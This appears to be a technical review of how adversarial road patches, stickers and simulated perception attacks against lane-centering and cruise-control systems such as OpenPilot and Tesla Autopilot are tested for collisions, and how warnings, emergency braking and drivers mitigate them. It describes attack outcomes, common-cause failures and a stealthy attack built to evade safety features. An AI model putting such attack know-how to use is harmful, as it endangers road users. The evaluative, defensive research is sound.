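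If the left lane goes the same way and also has a limit of 45 mph, the difference in speed is zero. The frame scores 0.8, at the top of a band that Gamerdinger and colleagues describe as good, with a low risk of damage to the bodywork. If the left lane is oncoming, the speeds add up to 40 metres a second and the frame scores 0, which they describe as a high risk of fatality. In both cases, the lateral deviation would be 0.3 metres and a lane-departure test would record one departure.

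This improves on the measures used on recorded drives, but the example also shows that the score is blunt. An error of 0.3 metres would score 0, with the car 1.5 centimetres over the line and still 27 centimetres from an oncoming car. An error of 0.23 metres would also score 0, even though the car would still be inside its lane, while an error of 0.22 metres would score about 0.81. Gamerdinger and colleagues wanted a strict metric, and a sudden drop near the line is one way to get it. However, a score of 0 doesn't distinguish a car that is still in its lane from one that is in the path of a truck.

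The score also reaches its minimum of 0 at a low closing speed. Two vehicles driving towards each other at slightly more than 30 km/h each exceed the limit of 16.7 metres a second (60 km/h). A city street at 50 km/h and a country road at 100 km/h therefore both score 0 beside an oncoming lane.

More important for road attacks, the metric uses the speed limit of the neighbouring lane regardless of whether a vehicle is there. The oncoming lane scores 0 whether it carries 1,200 vehicles an hour, 60, or none. This is defensible if the aim is to judge the detector, which deserves no credit for failing when there happens to be little traffic. But the score reflects how severe a collision would be without accounting for how likely it is. The metric also puts everything beside a paved road in one category, so it does not distinguish a concrete wall from a mown verge.

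Finally, LSM is a component-level evaluation. It assumes that the car follows the detected centre line, and it doesn't model a controller, a steering cap, or later frames in which the detector might recover. A patch that fooled the detector for a few frames could produce several scores of 0 but hardly change the car's path.

### Results in the CARLA simulator

Gamerdinger and colleagues tried the metric on two of the detectors that Sato and Chen had attacked, UltraFast and LaneATT. They used the CARLA simulator because lane-detection datasets lack the exact maps and vehicle data that the metric requires. They ran four motorway scenes, three rural scenes and three town scenes, each lasting ten seconds (100 frames), and none of the scenes included an attack.

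| Scenes | UltraFast, average score | LaneATT, average score |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway 1 to 3 | 0.87 to 0.93 | 0.96 to 0.97 |
| Motorway 4 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Rural | 0.47 to 0.49 | 0.13 to 0.67 |
| Town | 0.28 to 0.52 | 0.39 to 0.73 |

The motorway results show why the score should account for lane width. UltraFast was off by about 0.3 metres on the first three motorways, enough to fail many of the usual point-by-point checks, but it scored high because the lanes were wide enough for the car to stay inside them. In a 2.7-metre lane, the same error would have put the RAV4 over the line.

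Rankings also changed. UltraFast did better in the first town than in the third by F1 score, a standard measure that combines missed and false points (0.43 against 0.29), but worse by safety score (0.28 against 0.52).

The low averages are weak evidence of what was beside the road. In the towns, the right-hand lane line was the kerb, and both detectors failed to find the lane in many frames, which automatically score 0. UltraFast's rural frames mostly scored close to 0 or close to 1, depending on whether it detected the lane. Their average of 0.47 falls into the band for a low probability of minor injuries, but the detector worked well about half the time and missed the lane the rest of the time.

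The paper demonstrates the third step separately only once, in a case with a sidewalk next to the lane. A car at 50 km/h follows a right-hand line that bends toward the sidewalk for about ten metres, and the score is 0, although 83% of the detected points are correct. None of the constructed cases has an oncoming lane, so the paper's results do not isolate the hazard that the metric penalises most heavily.

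### Adding the vehicles themselves

In *EPSM*, Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025) concede that LSM ignores other traffic, and combine it with a score for detecting objects. They weight each object by its criticality (how soon and how closely it will meet the ego vehicle) multiplied by the likely severity of a crash. TTC covers only vehicles on a collision course, so they add the time and distance of the closest encounter, which also account for a truck about to pass very near.

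The test of the combined score used 4,995 frames from 159 simulated accident scenes, with artificial sensors that made errors at a set rate. In one scene, the ego vehicle fails to detect a car coming from the left at a junction. The object score depends on the particular vehicle and its position, and over 28 frames it falls from 0.74 to 0.04 as the car gets nearer, while the F1 score for object detection stays between 0.76 and 0.93.

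But the object part penalises the system for missing vehicles. A road patch bends the detected lane, and the system may still detect the truck. If it detects every object and the lane score is 0, the formula gives about 0.13, which is still in the worst band. The method then adds a small bonus because no undetected object is in the detected lane.

The bonus makes sense for a car that brakes or steers away from whatever it detects, but much less for a lane-centering system that follows the lines and leaves the truck to a separate emergency brake. Whether detecting the truck would prevent the crash depends on the rest of the driving system, and neither metric involves running it.

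## Trials with a barrier, an oncoming truck or boxes beside the lane

A direct way to test whether a lane departure ends in a collision is to put an obstacle beyond the lane line and run the whole driving system. Sato and colleagues did this first in a simulator and then with a real car for the final version of the road-patch study, which appeared in August 2021.

### A barrier and a truck in the simulator

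Sato and colleagues connected OpenPilot 0.6.6, configured for a Toyota RAV4, to the LGSVL simulator. LGSVL draws each camera picture from the car's current position, so a truck keeps its proper shape, unlike in the redrawn recordings. The simulator could not keep up with a hundred steering commands a second, so the researchers ran it one picture at a time and applied five commands after each.

They built two scenes and placed a patch on the road in each:

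| | Highway | Local road |
|---|---|---|
| Lane width | 3.6 m | 2.7 m |
| Speed of the ego vehicle | 65 mph (29 m/s) | 45 mph (20 m/s) |
| Hazard to the left | Concrete barrier | Truck in the opposite lane |
| Greatest deviation, on average | 0.76 m | 0.55 m |
| Time until impact, on average | 0.97 s | 1.36 s |

The car started 50 or 100 metres before the patch, at one of nine positions across the width of its lane, and the researchers report ten runs from each of these 18 starting positions. That would be 180 runs per scene, but the paper's results table lists 100 collisions in 100 runs. Every run with the patch ended in a collision. Without the patch, the car stayed within two centimetres of its path on average and hit nothing.

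In the highway scene, the car bounced off the barrier. On the local road, it struck the front of the truck, and both vehicles stopped.

The starting position made little difference because OpenPilot steered the car back toward the centre of the lane before the patch took effect. On the highway, the largest deviation varied by only about five millimetres between runs. The result was therefore repeatable in the two scenes tested, but the runs provide little information about other roads. The patch was also 70 metres long, almost twice the usual length in the recorded-drive tests.

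### How much the two hazards add

The barrier scene adds little to a lane-departure test. A car of the reference width touches the line of a 3.6-metre lane after moving 0.735 metres sideways, and the simulated car had moved 0.76 metres on average when it hit the barrier. If the simulated car was about as wide, the barrier stood two or three centimetres beyond the line, and almost any departure to the left would have caused a collision.

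The truck scene is more informative because it shows that the patch kept working after the car had crossed the lane line. In a 2.7-metre lane, the car reaches the line after moving 0.285 metres sideways, and it had moved 0.55 metres on average when it hit the truck. By the geometry in the previous section, a car that far over would overlap the front of a 2.55-metre-wide truck by about 19 centimetres if the truck kept to the middle of its lane.

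The truck also had to arrive at the right moment for the car to hit it. *Demo*, a short companion paper by Sato, Shen and colleagues, describes the truck as a vehicle that the simulator drives along the opposite lane. If it was going at 45 mph, like the car, it was about 55 metres away when the car began to swerve. A truck one second ahead of it would have gone past before the car had moved far sideways. The 100% collision rate therefore applies when a truck arrives at the worst time, and doesn't measure how often that would happen.

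Nothing in the simulation could have prevented the collision. OpenPilot controlled only the steering, a simple program held the speed constant, and the researchers did not simulate a driver, warnings or emergency braking.

### Ten runs with a real car

The researchers used a real car to test whether ordinary safety functions would have helped. They installed OpenPilot in a 2019 Toyota Camry to provide lane centering, adaptive cruise control and lane departure warning (LDW), which alerts the driver when the car is leaving its lane. The Camry's own equipment provided forward collision warning (FCW), which alerts the driver when a collision ahead is likely, and automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes without driver input when it predicts an imminent collision.

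The trial took place in daylight on a rarely used dead-end road with a double yellow line. The researchers put cardboard boxes just outside the car's lane to represent a barrier or an obstacle in the opposite lane. They drove at about 28 mph (45 km/h), the lowest speed at which OpenPilot would engage on this car, and made ten runs with the attack and ten without.

The car hit the boxes in all ten attacked runs, five times with its front and five times with its side. It never touched them in the ten normal runs. Sato and colleagues attribute the difference between front and side collisions to small variations in the car's motion and in the timing of the attack.

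Instead of laying a patch on the road, the researchers changed OpenPilot's code to replace the lane detector's output with a sequence of false lane lines recorded in the simulator at the same speed, so they did not have to block the road to lay and remove a patch. They also argued that they had already tested a printed patch's effect on the detector on their miniature road, where the steering command stayed between 20 and 24 degrees to the left under 12 lighting conditions.

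However, the replayed false lines continued regardless of where the Camry was, which removed part of the closed loop and gave the detector no chance to recover. The trial therefore shows what a real car does after its lane detector has failed in this way, but not whether a printed patch would cause that failure on a real road. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that they never tested the complete attack on a full-size car, because of the minimum speed and the lack of a private test site.

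### Collision warning and emergency braking

The FCW sounded in five of the ten collisions, on average 0.46 seconds before impact. At 28 mph, the car was then less than six metres from the boxes. No driver reacts instantly, but even braking at 7.5 metres per second squared from the moment of the warning would only have slowed the car to about 19 mph (30 km/h) at impact, removing just over half of the impact energy.

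The warning probably came late because the car was not on course to hit the boxes until it turned toward them. A collision warning that sounded for everything beside the road would be useless in ordinary driving.

The researchers never saw the AEB activate, although it was available because Toyota switches it on and off together with the FCW. They found a likely explanation in the owner's manual, according to which the AEB brakes only when a collision is extremely likely. This prevents needless hard braking but leaves very little time to brake when the car swerves toward an object.

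The false lane lines did not affect the Camry's own sensors, so these results show how real equipment handled real objects. They are still weak evidence about emergency braking in general. An AEB that worked in a quarter of such cases would fail in all ten runs about one time in 18. In *WIP*, a workshop paper on the same trial, Sato, Shen and colleagues also concede that the boxes were smaller than the objects used in the crash tests they took as a model, so a system that ignored the boxes may well brake for a truck.

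Sato and colleagues support their finding with an earlier report that automatic emergency braking in popular cars failed to avoid 60% of crashes, but according to its title, the article they cite is about failures to protect pedestrians. Later researchers tested emergency braking in simulated attacks with other vehicles on the road.

### Why the lane departure warning did not sound

The lane departure warning (LDW) never sounded, although the car left its lane in all ten attacked runs. The LDW used the same lane detection as the steering, so the error that caused the departure also kept the LDW from detecting it.

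A lane departure warning typically compares the car's position with the detected lane lines. Suppose a car of the reference width is half a metre left of the centre of a 2.7-metre lane, so its left side is 21.5 centimetres beyond the line. If the detector also places the whole lane half a metre too far left, the software calculates that the car is centred, with 28.5 centimetres to spare on each side. The warning does not sound because it is working correctly with false lane positions.

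Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because a single fault disables two functions that seem to be separate layers of protection. The car in this example could keep drifting, and the warning would stay off, as long as the false lane moved with it.

In the Camry trial, both functions were bound to fail together because the researchers replaced the output that both used. A warning with its own camera and lane detector would be more independent, but the trial does not show how it would have behaved, and a real patch might fool both detectors. On the recorded drives, a patch designed for one version of OpenPilot's detector also worked against another version 63% of the time on average.

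A better check would use information that paint on the road cannot change. Sato and colleagues discuss software that could compare the lanes the camera detects with a detailed map. They note that ordinary driver-assistance systems at the time generally lacked such maps, which are expensive to keep up to date. The map and the camera's output can also differ without an attack, for instance because the car's satellite position is slightly off, and a driver who gets many false alarms may switch the warning off.

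The other option they consider is laser ranging (lidar), which can detect lane lines by the way the paint reflects the laser. But at the time, a suitable unit typically cost at least $4,000.

### Tencent's stickers and the oncoming lane

The Tesla demonstration mentioned at the beginning of this report used real stickers on a road surface. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot*, from March 2019, describes tests of Autopilot version 2018.6.1. The car was a Model S 75, according to Naked Security's news article *Researchers trick Tesla's Autopilot into driving into oncoming traffic*.

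The researchers first tried to make Autopilot miss a lane line. They succeeded only with patches that a driver would notice, and concluded that the lane recognition was robust. They then looked for small marks that the system would mistake for a line.

They put a few small stickers on the ground in a junction, where the painted lines stopped. Autopilot treated the stickers as a continuation of its lane's right-hand line and followed them left across the junction. On the far side, the car took the wrong painted line as its right-hand boundary and entered the oncoming lane.

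This outcome is more specific than a lane departure because it includes the direction of travel in the lane the car entered. The account of the test doesn't mention an oncoming vehicle, the car's speed or the number of runs. The test, which took place in a controlled environment according to the Naked Security article, therefore doesn't fully support the article's headline. It shows that a production car could steer into the oncoming lane, but not how reliably it would do so or whether it would have braked for a vehicle there.

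Tencent Keen Security Lab blamed the result on the system steering by camera-based lane recognition alone. The researchers argued that a car on public roads must be able to recognise an oncoming lane and should ignore any line that leads into one. Unlike an LDW, this safeguard would have to work in a junction, where there is no line to cross, and determine which way traffic runs.

Sato and colleagues object that lane centering is not meant to work at a junction without lane lines. They drew false lines on recorded roads that had lane lines, and with a painted area 12 metres long, the car left its lane in only 2.5% of cases. The stickers in Tencent's test covered less than five metres. Tencent's test is therefore a poor guide to what would happen on a marked road, although drivers do use these systems on roads with junctions.

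### Could the driver have prevented it?

Tesla did not dispute that the car had followed the stickers, but called the demonstration "not a real-world concern" in a reply that Tencent Keen Security Lab published with a summary of the research. The company said that a driver can override Autopilot at any time with the steering wheel or the brakes, and should always be ready to do so.

Whether the driver could intervene depends on how much time there is. Tencent's account gives no timings, but the road-patch study by Sato and colleagues does. They argue that if the odd-looking patch has already made a driver alert, this can shorten the time needed to notice the danger, but not the 0.75 seconds needed to act. If the car leaves its lane one second after it starts to swerve, the driver has a quarter of a second to notice.

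In the truck scene, the impact came 1.36 seconds after the patch took effect, so by the same reasoning the driver had about 0.6 seconds to notice. The driver would actually have less time, because the car also needs time to respond to the wheel. Tesla's argument is more convincing for a slow turn across a junction, with a truck in plain view, than for a sudden swerve at 45 mph. None of these trials measured what drivers do in either case.

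### One hazard in a chosen place

In all three trials, the car moved to the left. None included a hazard to the right, such as a cyclist, a parked car, a pedestrian on the shoulder or a ditch. Each collision trial had a single hazard, placed where the attacked car would reach it, so the collision rate depends partly on the researchers' choice of position. They do not report the distance between the lane line and the boxes. The same attack might have caused fewer collisions if the boxes had been two metres further away.

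The boxes also stand still, unlike an oncoming truck. A truck would have closed the gap to the Camry faster, but it would have been much easier to detect, and its driver could have braked or swerved.

Only the simulation had a patch on the road, and it ran without the safety functions that the Camry had. Combining the two results means assuming that a real patch would produce the same false lane lines in a moving car as the simulated one did.

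### No repeat on current production cars

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated these collision trials on a production car's own lane-centering system. The 100% collision rates therefore apply to OpenPilot 0.6.6 in the simulator and to a 2019 Camry with replayed lane lines, and are not estimates for cars now on sale.

The closest later result is the 2026 trial described earlier, in which strips of sunlight led a car with a Comma 3X out of its lane and into a barrier. That attack acted through the camera on a real road, but the Comma 3X, an add-on device, provided the lane centering.

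Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, studied shadows, tyre tracks and other marks that nobody had designed to deceive a car. They ran OpenPilot in the CARLA simulator on eight scenes, five times each, and in one scene tyre marks led the car into a wall. However, their score was still based on whether the car moved more than 0.285 metres sideways within 2.5 seconds, and they mention the collision only as an example.

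They applied the same score to LMDrive, a driving agent built around a language model. The score was 77.5% with the misleading marks and 11.25% without them, so the threshold also counted some ordinary driving as failure. Counting collisions would have shown how many of these movements led to a crash.

Zhang and colleagues counted collisions when they drove two small robots around a tabletop road. One robot finished 32 of 40 runs without a collision on the normal road, but 9 of 40 with shadows or simulated road damage. The other robot's collision-free runs fell from 23 to 4. Testers can repeat collisions cheaply at this scale, but the first robot moved at 0.2 metres a second and chose a direction twice a second, conditions very different from those of a car at 45 mph.

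Researchers still test attacks on production cars. For *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), they drove cars from leading brands past altered traffic signs ten times per scenario. They counted the attack as successful if the car's display showed the wrong sign, so nobody had to risk a crash. The attack succeeded in 97% of runs.

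A trial meant to end in a collision is much harder to arrange. Chen and colleagues built a simulation instead, citing the time, the expense and the danger to people and vehicles.

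## Simulations that combine several hazards, emergency braking and a driver

The collision trials each put one hazard beside one lane. In traffic, a car that leaves its lane may face an oncoming truck, a second car alongside and a third braking ahead, and reacting to one changes what happens with the others. For example, a driver who brakes for the car ahead will meet the truck at a different moment. A simulator can combine these hazards with emergency braking and a simulated driver in one run, but the tester still has to choose which combinations to test.

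### From a description to a single run

Testers commonly describe traffic situations at three levels of detail, following a scheme from *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel and colleagues, 2018). A functional scenario describes the situation in words, such as "a car drives over a misleading patch while a truck approaches in the opposite lane". A logical scenario replaces the words with parameter ranges. For example, the car travels at 40 to 65 mph, the lanes are 2.7 to 3.6 metres wide, and the truck is 20 to 200 metres away when the car reaches the patch. A concrete scenario sets each parameter to a single value, such as 45 mph, 2.7 metres and 55 metres.

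A simulator can run only concrete scenarios, and a continuous range of parameter values contains infinitely many of them. Menzel and colleagues add that a concrete scenario becomes a test case only when the tester states what the car should do. In a test of a road patch, the tester could require the car to stay in its lane, to hit nothing, or both. A car that brakes to a stop in its lane meets both requirements, unless the tester also counts being hit from behind as a failure.

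The description in words also limits the later steps, because if it does not mention a truck, no choice of speeds and distances will produce one. The same limit applies to scenarios from official documents. According to *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025), a carmaker derived logical scenarios for a lane-keeping system from a UN regulation.

### Eleven runs instead of 243

Consider a road with two lanes in each direction and no median. The ego vehicle drives in the inner lane at 45 mph, so oncoming traffic is directly to its left, a lane in its own direction is to its right, and the road edge lies beyond that lane. The tester varies five factors, each with three levels:

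| Factor | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming vehicle | None | Truck that draws level 1.5 s after the car reaches the patch | Truck that draws level after 3 s |
| Lead vehicle (ahead in the same lane) | None | Keeps a steady speed | Brakes to a stop |
| Adjacent vehicle | None | Alongside | Just behind |
| Road edge | Empty shoulder | Barrier | Cyclist on the shoulder |
| Driver reaction | None | After 1 s | After 2.5 s |

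Five factors with three levels each give 243 combinations. A common way to reduce the number of runs is to require only that every pair of levels from two different factors occurs in at least one run, for example a late truck with a driver who doesn't react. The five factors form ten pairs, each with nine combinations of levels, so there are 90 pairs of levels to cover. Each run covers ten of them.

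Nine runs would therefore be enough if no pair ever occurred twice, but with five factors that is impossible. Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues (2010), in *Covering and radius-covering arrays*, give 11 as the exact minimum for five factors at three levels. Hiess and Kampel (2025), in *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays*, cite the same lower limit from an earlier computer calculation. The following 11 runs cover all 90 pairs:

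| Run | Oncoming truck | Lead vehicle | Adjacent vehicle | Road edge | Driver reacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | None | Empty | Never |
| 2 | None | Steady | Alongside | Barrier | After 1 s |
| 3 | None | Brakes | Behind | Cyclist | After 2.5 s |
| 4 | At 1.5 s | None | Alongside | Barrier | After 2.5 s |
| 5 | At 1.5 s | Steady | None | Cyclist | After 1 s |
| 6 | At 1.5 s | Brakes | Alongside | Empty | After 1 s |
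| 7 | At 1.5 s | Brakes | Behind | Barrier | Never |
| 8 | At 3 s | None | Behind | Cyclist | After 1 s |
| 9 | At 3 s | Brakes | None | Barrier | After 2.5 s |
| 10 | At 3 s | Steady | Alongside | Cyclist | Never |
| 11 | At 3 s | Steady | Behind | Empty | After 2.5 s |

Only run 1 is the familiar test on an empty road.

Extra factors add few runs with this method. According to Colbourn and colleagues' figures, a sixth factor with three levels, such as the weather, would raise the minimum to 12 runs, and a seventh would not raise it further. Testing every combination of all seven factors would take 2,187 runs. Developers already test driving systems this way. *ComOpT* (2021) describes a tool that picks each new scenario to cover as many untested combinations as possible. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) reports that the tool found numerous failures in Apollo, an open-source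 driving system.

### What pairs can miss

The 11 runs contain only 110 of the 270 possible combinations of three levels. No run combines a truck at 1.5 seconds, a lead vehicle that brakes, and a driver who needs 2.5 seconds. That could easily be the worst case, since the driver faces two dangers and has little time. Covering every combination of three levels would take at least 33 runs.

How much it matters to test hazards in combination depends on how many factors it takes to cause a failure. Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2018), in *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, cite studies in which testing combinations of two to four factors would find more than 90% of software failures. Hiess and Kampel say that failures usually involve at most four to six factors. These figures describe software faults, but a crash also depends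 on where several vehicles are at a given moment.

Testing only a few fixed values works especially poorly for arrival times. A truck that draws level at 1.5 seconds hits the car only if the patch has moved the car far enough by then. A slightly weaker patch could cause no crash in that run, but cause one if the truck came half a second later. Tuncali and colleagues therefore use the short list for factors with a few distinct levels, and use a search program to look for dangerous values of the continuous ones. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes another method, which gives each level a range and draws random values from it.

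One hazard can also prevent a run from testing another. If the patch pushes the car to the right in run 2, the car hits the vehicle alongside and never gets near the barrier, although the table lists the barrier as tested. If the patch pushes the car to the left, the barrier matters only if the driver or the controller steers back too far. The tester should run the list once for each direction and record what the car hit first and how close it came to every hazard.

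### The same runs without the patch

Every run needs a matching run that is identical except that it has no patch. A lead vehicle brakes to a stop in four of the 11 runs, and a driving system may hit it even without an attack. Without the matching run, the tester would blame the patch for the crash. The comparison also shows whether a safety feature brakes hard when nothing is wrong.

The same matching runs work for both directions of the patch, so the tester needs 33 different runs. Driving software connected to a simulator doesn't behave identically every time, so the tester repeats each run ten times, for a total of 330. At 100 seconds per run, that takes about nine hours. The full 243 combinations would take 7,290 runs, or eight and a half days, which is still practical for one version of the software. The short list becomes more useful when a tester wants to compare many patches or software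 versions, or repeat some runs with a real car.

### OpenPilot 0.9.7 in six traffic scenarios

Chen and colleagues ran the fullest published test of a road attack with emergency braking and a driver. They connected OpenPilot 0.9.7 to MetaDrive, an open-source driving simulator, and based their six scenarios on a US government list of situations that commonly precede crashes. In each scenario, the ego vehicle drives at 50 mph (80 km/h) and catches up with a slower lead vehicle, which starts 60 or 230 metres ahead. The road has straight stretches and curves, and the weather is dry and bright.

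Without an attack, Chen and colleagues ran each scenario 20 times:

| Scenario | Accidents in 20 runs | Closest to a lane line |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Lead vehicle keeps to 30 mph | 0 | 0.45 m |
| 2. Lead vehicle speeds up from 30 to 40 mph | 0 | 0.49 m |
| 3. Lead vehicle slows from 40 to 30 mph | 1 | 0.07 m |
| 4. Lead vehicle brakes suddenly to a stop | 10 | 0.63 m |
| 5. Another car cuts in from the next lane | 1 | 0.44 m |
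| 6. The nearer of two lead vehicles changes lanes | 0 | 0.59 m |

OpenPilot had an accident in 12 of 120 normal runs, ten of them in scenario 4. The collision warning sounded, but the car had entered the curve too fast to stop in time. In scenario 3, the car came within seven centimetres of the lane line even without an attack.

The researchers then simulated three attacks. The distance attack represents a patch on the back of the lead vehicle and makes OpenPilot overestimate the gap by 10 to 38 metres. The curvature attack represents a patch on the road and bends the path OpenPilot intends to follow. The mixed attack does both. For each combination of safety features, the researchers ran each attack ten times per scenario and starting distance, which makes 120 runs per attack and 360 in total.

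These features were:

- **Automatic emergency braking.** The brake acts on the time to collision with the lead vehicle. The shared version uses the same distance estimate as OpenPilot, so the distance attack deceives it as well. The independent version has its own accurate sensor.
- **A command check**, modelled on a safety device that OpenPilot uses in real cars. It blocks commands outside a safe range, such as acceleration above 2 metres per second squared.
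- **A simulated driver**, who acts 2.5 seconds after noticing a problem. The driver brakes after a collision warning, unexpected acceleration or a car cutting in, and steers back to the centre after a lane departure warning or when the car is less than half a metre from a lane line.
- **A learned mitigation**, a neural network that takes over when OpenPilot's commands differ too much from what it would expect.

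The table gives the share of runs that ended in each type of accident. The first number in each cell is for collisions with the lead vehicle, and the second is for leaving the lane or hitting a vehicle at the side.

| Active safety features | Distance attack | Curvature attack | Mixed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% / 17.5% | 0% / 100% | 4.2% / 95.8% |
| Driver | 51.2% / 0.8% | 0% / 51.7% | 8.3% / 22.5% |
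| Driver and command check | 55.0% / 0% | 0% / 54.2% | 7.5% / 54.2% |
| Driver, check and shared AEB | 49.2% / 0% | 0% / 52.7% | 8.3% / 41.7% |
| Driver, check and independent AEB | 0% / 0% | 0% / 46.7% | 0% / 48.3% |
| Shared AEB | 80.8% / 0% | 0% / 60.0% | 6.7% / 67.5% |
| Independent AEB | 0% / 0% | 0% / 59.2% | 0% / 58.3% |
| Learned mitigation | 1.7% / 65.8% | 0% / 60.0% | 0% / 76.9% |

Chen and colleagues' results for the distance attack with only a driver probably contain a misprint. They report that 40% of accidents were prevented, but this figure and the other two, 51.2% and 0.8%, add up to 92%. If the collision rate were 59.2% (71 of 120 runs) instead of 51.2%, the total would be 100%.

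Without safety features, every attacked run ended in an accident. The distance attack doesn't directly change the steering, but the car still left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it in 17.5% of runs. Chen and colleagues explain that this happened when the car took curves too fast or changed lanes to avoid a car that had cut in.

### Emergency braking helps if there is something to brake for

The independent AEB, which used a separate sensor, prevented every accident from the distance attack. The shared AEB prevented only 19.2%, because it relied on the same false distance as the cruise control. The same kind of common-cause failure kept the lane departure warning silent in the Camry trial.

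Against the curvature attack, the independent AEB prevented 40.8% of accidents and the shared AEB prevented 40%. The results were similar because this attack doesn't change the distance estimate. An AEB doesn't steer, but braking still helped. Chen and colleagues explain that the car was accelerating towards the lead vehicle, which triggered the AEB, and the car stopped before it left the lane.

That protection depends on a lead vehicle, which all six scenarios include. The AEB calculates the time to collision only for the lead vehicle, so without one, it would not have braked on the same patch, even for an oncoming truck. The 41% is therefore weak evidence about the lane-centering situation in the recorded-drive tests, where the road ahead was clear.

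Braking also has to begin early. From 50 mph, a hard stop at 7.5 metres per second squared takes about 33 metres. Over that distance, a car that keeps a heading two degrees to the left moves 1.2 metres sideways. A car of the reference width has only 0.735 metres of room in a 3.6-metre lane, so to stay in the lane it must either brake before it has turned that far or steer back.

The simulated AEB braked early. By the study's formula, it applies 90% of full braking once the time to collision falls below the car's speed divided by 3.8, which is 5.9 seconds at 50 mph. A real system that brakes only when a collision is extremely likely, like the Camry's, might have prevented fewer accidents.

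### The driver's share

The driver alone prevented 48.3% of accidents from the curvature attack. Chen and colleagues' simulation counted leaving the lane as an accident in itself, so when the driver prevented one, the car must still have been in its lane 2.5 seconds after the driver noticed something. In those runs, the simulated attack was slower than the patch in the earlier road-patch study, where the car was out of its lane after 0.9 seconds on average.

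The simulated driver also noticed problems early. The rule to steer back when the car is within half a metre of a lane line would have applied during normal driving in four of the six scenarios, judging by the distances without an attack. The curvature attack changed only the path that OpenPilot planned, so the lane lines used for the departure warning presumably stayed correct, unlike in the Camry trial. A real patch might take away that warning, although a real driver can still look at the road.

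Chen and colleagues repeated the runs with other reaction times and no safety feature except the driver:

| Reaction time | Distance attack prevented | Curvature attack prevented | Mixed attack prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 53.3% | 77.5% | 70.8% |
| 1.5 s | 55.0% | 55.8% | 70.0% |
| 2.0 s | 55.0% | 58.1% | 68.3% |
| 2.5 s | 40.0% | 48.3% | 69.2% |
| 3.0 s | 43.3% | 52.5% | 60.8% |
| 3.5 s | 41.7% | 40.0% | 53.3% |

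A very alert driver clearly helps against the curvature attack, but differences of four or five percentage points in the table mean little. Against that attack, a driver who took three seconds did slightly better than one who took 2.5, which is unlikely to be a real effect. The 120 runs for each attack are ten repeats of 12 situations, so a small change in one situation can alter ten results at once.

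Slippery roads made a larger difference. With the driver, the command check and the shared AEB all active, the system prevented 47.3% of accidents from the curvature attack on a dry road. It did almost as well with half the normal grip, roughly that of a road in heavy rain. With a quarter of the normal grip, as on ice, the rate fell to 18.3%. The researchers could not test darkness or glare because changing the light in MetaDrive made OpenPilot drive badly even without an attack.

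### When safety features get in each other's way

With the mixed attack, the driver alone prevented 69.2% of accidents. When Chen and colleagues added the command check and an AEB, the rate fell to 50% with the shared AEB and 51.7% with the independent one. They attribute the drop to the AEB overriding the driver in their simulation, because most accidents in these runs were lane departures, which a driver handles better than an AEB does.

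Automatic emergency braking (AEB) could plausibly conflict with the driver's steering. If the driver is steering back towards the centre of the lane when the AEB takes over, the car loses that correction and continues at an angle while it slows down. On a two-way road, it could stop across the centre line, in front of the truck the driver was trying to avoid.

However, the results don't show that the AEB caused the drop. The driver and the command check prevented only 38.3% without an AEB, and adding either version of the AEB raised that by 12 or 13 points. The large drop was between the driver alone and the driver with the check. It is hard to explain, because the check made little difference to the driver's results in the other two attacks.

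Chen and colleagues tested five of the eight possible combinations of the check, the driver and the independent AEB. They left out the check alone, the check with the AEB, and the driver with the AEB. Testing the driver with the AEB would have shown directly whether the AEB interferes with the driver. At 360 runs each, the three missing combinations would have taken about 30 hours of simulated driving.

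The driver's own rules may also conflict. When the simulated driver brakes, the steering angle does not change, so the driver cannot correct a drift while braking for the lead vehicle. Even so, braking may explain why the driver did better against the mixed attack than against the curvature attack alone, since a slower car takes longer to leave its lane. The driver braked in 64% of the mixed runs but only 30% of the curvature runs, probably because the distance attack made the car speed up noticeably.

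### A fix for one accident that causes another

The learned mitigation uses the car's speed, the distance to the lead vehicle, the positions of the lane lines and the most recent commands, all over the past 0.2 seconds. From these, it predicts what the accelerator and steering commands should be. A running total measures the disagreement with OpenPilot:

S(t + 1) = max(0, S(t) + δ − b)

Here δ is the difference between the two sets of commands at time t, and b is a small allowance for normal disagreement. When S passes a fixed limit, the network's commands replace OpenPilot's until the difference is small again. Chen and colleagues also gave the network accurate sensor data during the attack, as if the car had a second, undisturbed set of sensors.

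Against the distance attack, the mitigation cut collisions with the lead vehicle from 82.5% to 1.7%. In the same runs, lane departures and side collisions rose from 17.5% to 65.8%, because the network was poor at keeping the car centered in its lane. Counting both, the mitigation prevented 32.5% of accidents. A tester who checked only the lead vehicle would have judged it a near-complete success, while one who checked only the lane lines would have concluded that it made the car much less safe.

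The example is a simple network that Chen and colleagues trained as a comparison, so it is weak evidence about better designs. Like the test of Jiao and colleagues' braking defence, this test has no car following the ego vehicle in any of its six scenarios, although Chen and colleagues warn that OpenPilot's abrupt braking could cause rear-end collisions in heavy traffic. The score of any safety feature that works by braking is therefore slightly too high.

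### Simulated attacks and real ones

Chen and colleagues altered OpenPilot's outputs directly, by amounts that earlier studies had reported for successful patches. This lets them repeat an attack exactly, which makes sense for comparing safety features. But as they note, only some patches deceive the network, and only some of the resulting errors lead to unsafe driving. An accident rate of 100% without safety features means that the car cannot cope with such an error once it occurs, but it does not measure how often a patch would cause one.

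The attacks were also not designed to avoid the safety features. In *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested attacks that were. Instead of altering the road, they used malicious software to change the camera images during driving so that the car would misjudge the distance to the vehicle ahead. They ran OpenPilot in the CARLA simulator with a simulated driver and emergency braking. The driver and the safety features stopped every attack that used random changes or a standard method, but an attack designed to act at the worst moment and remain inconspicuous succeeded in 82.6% of cases.

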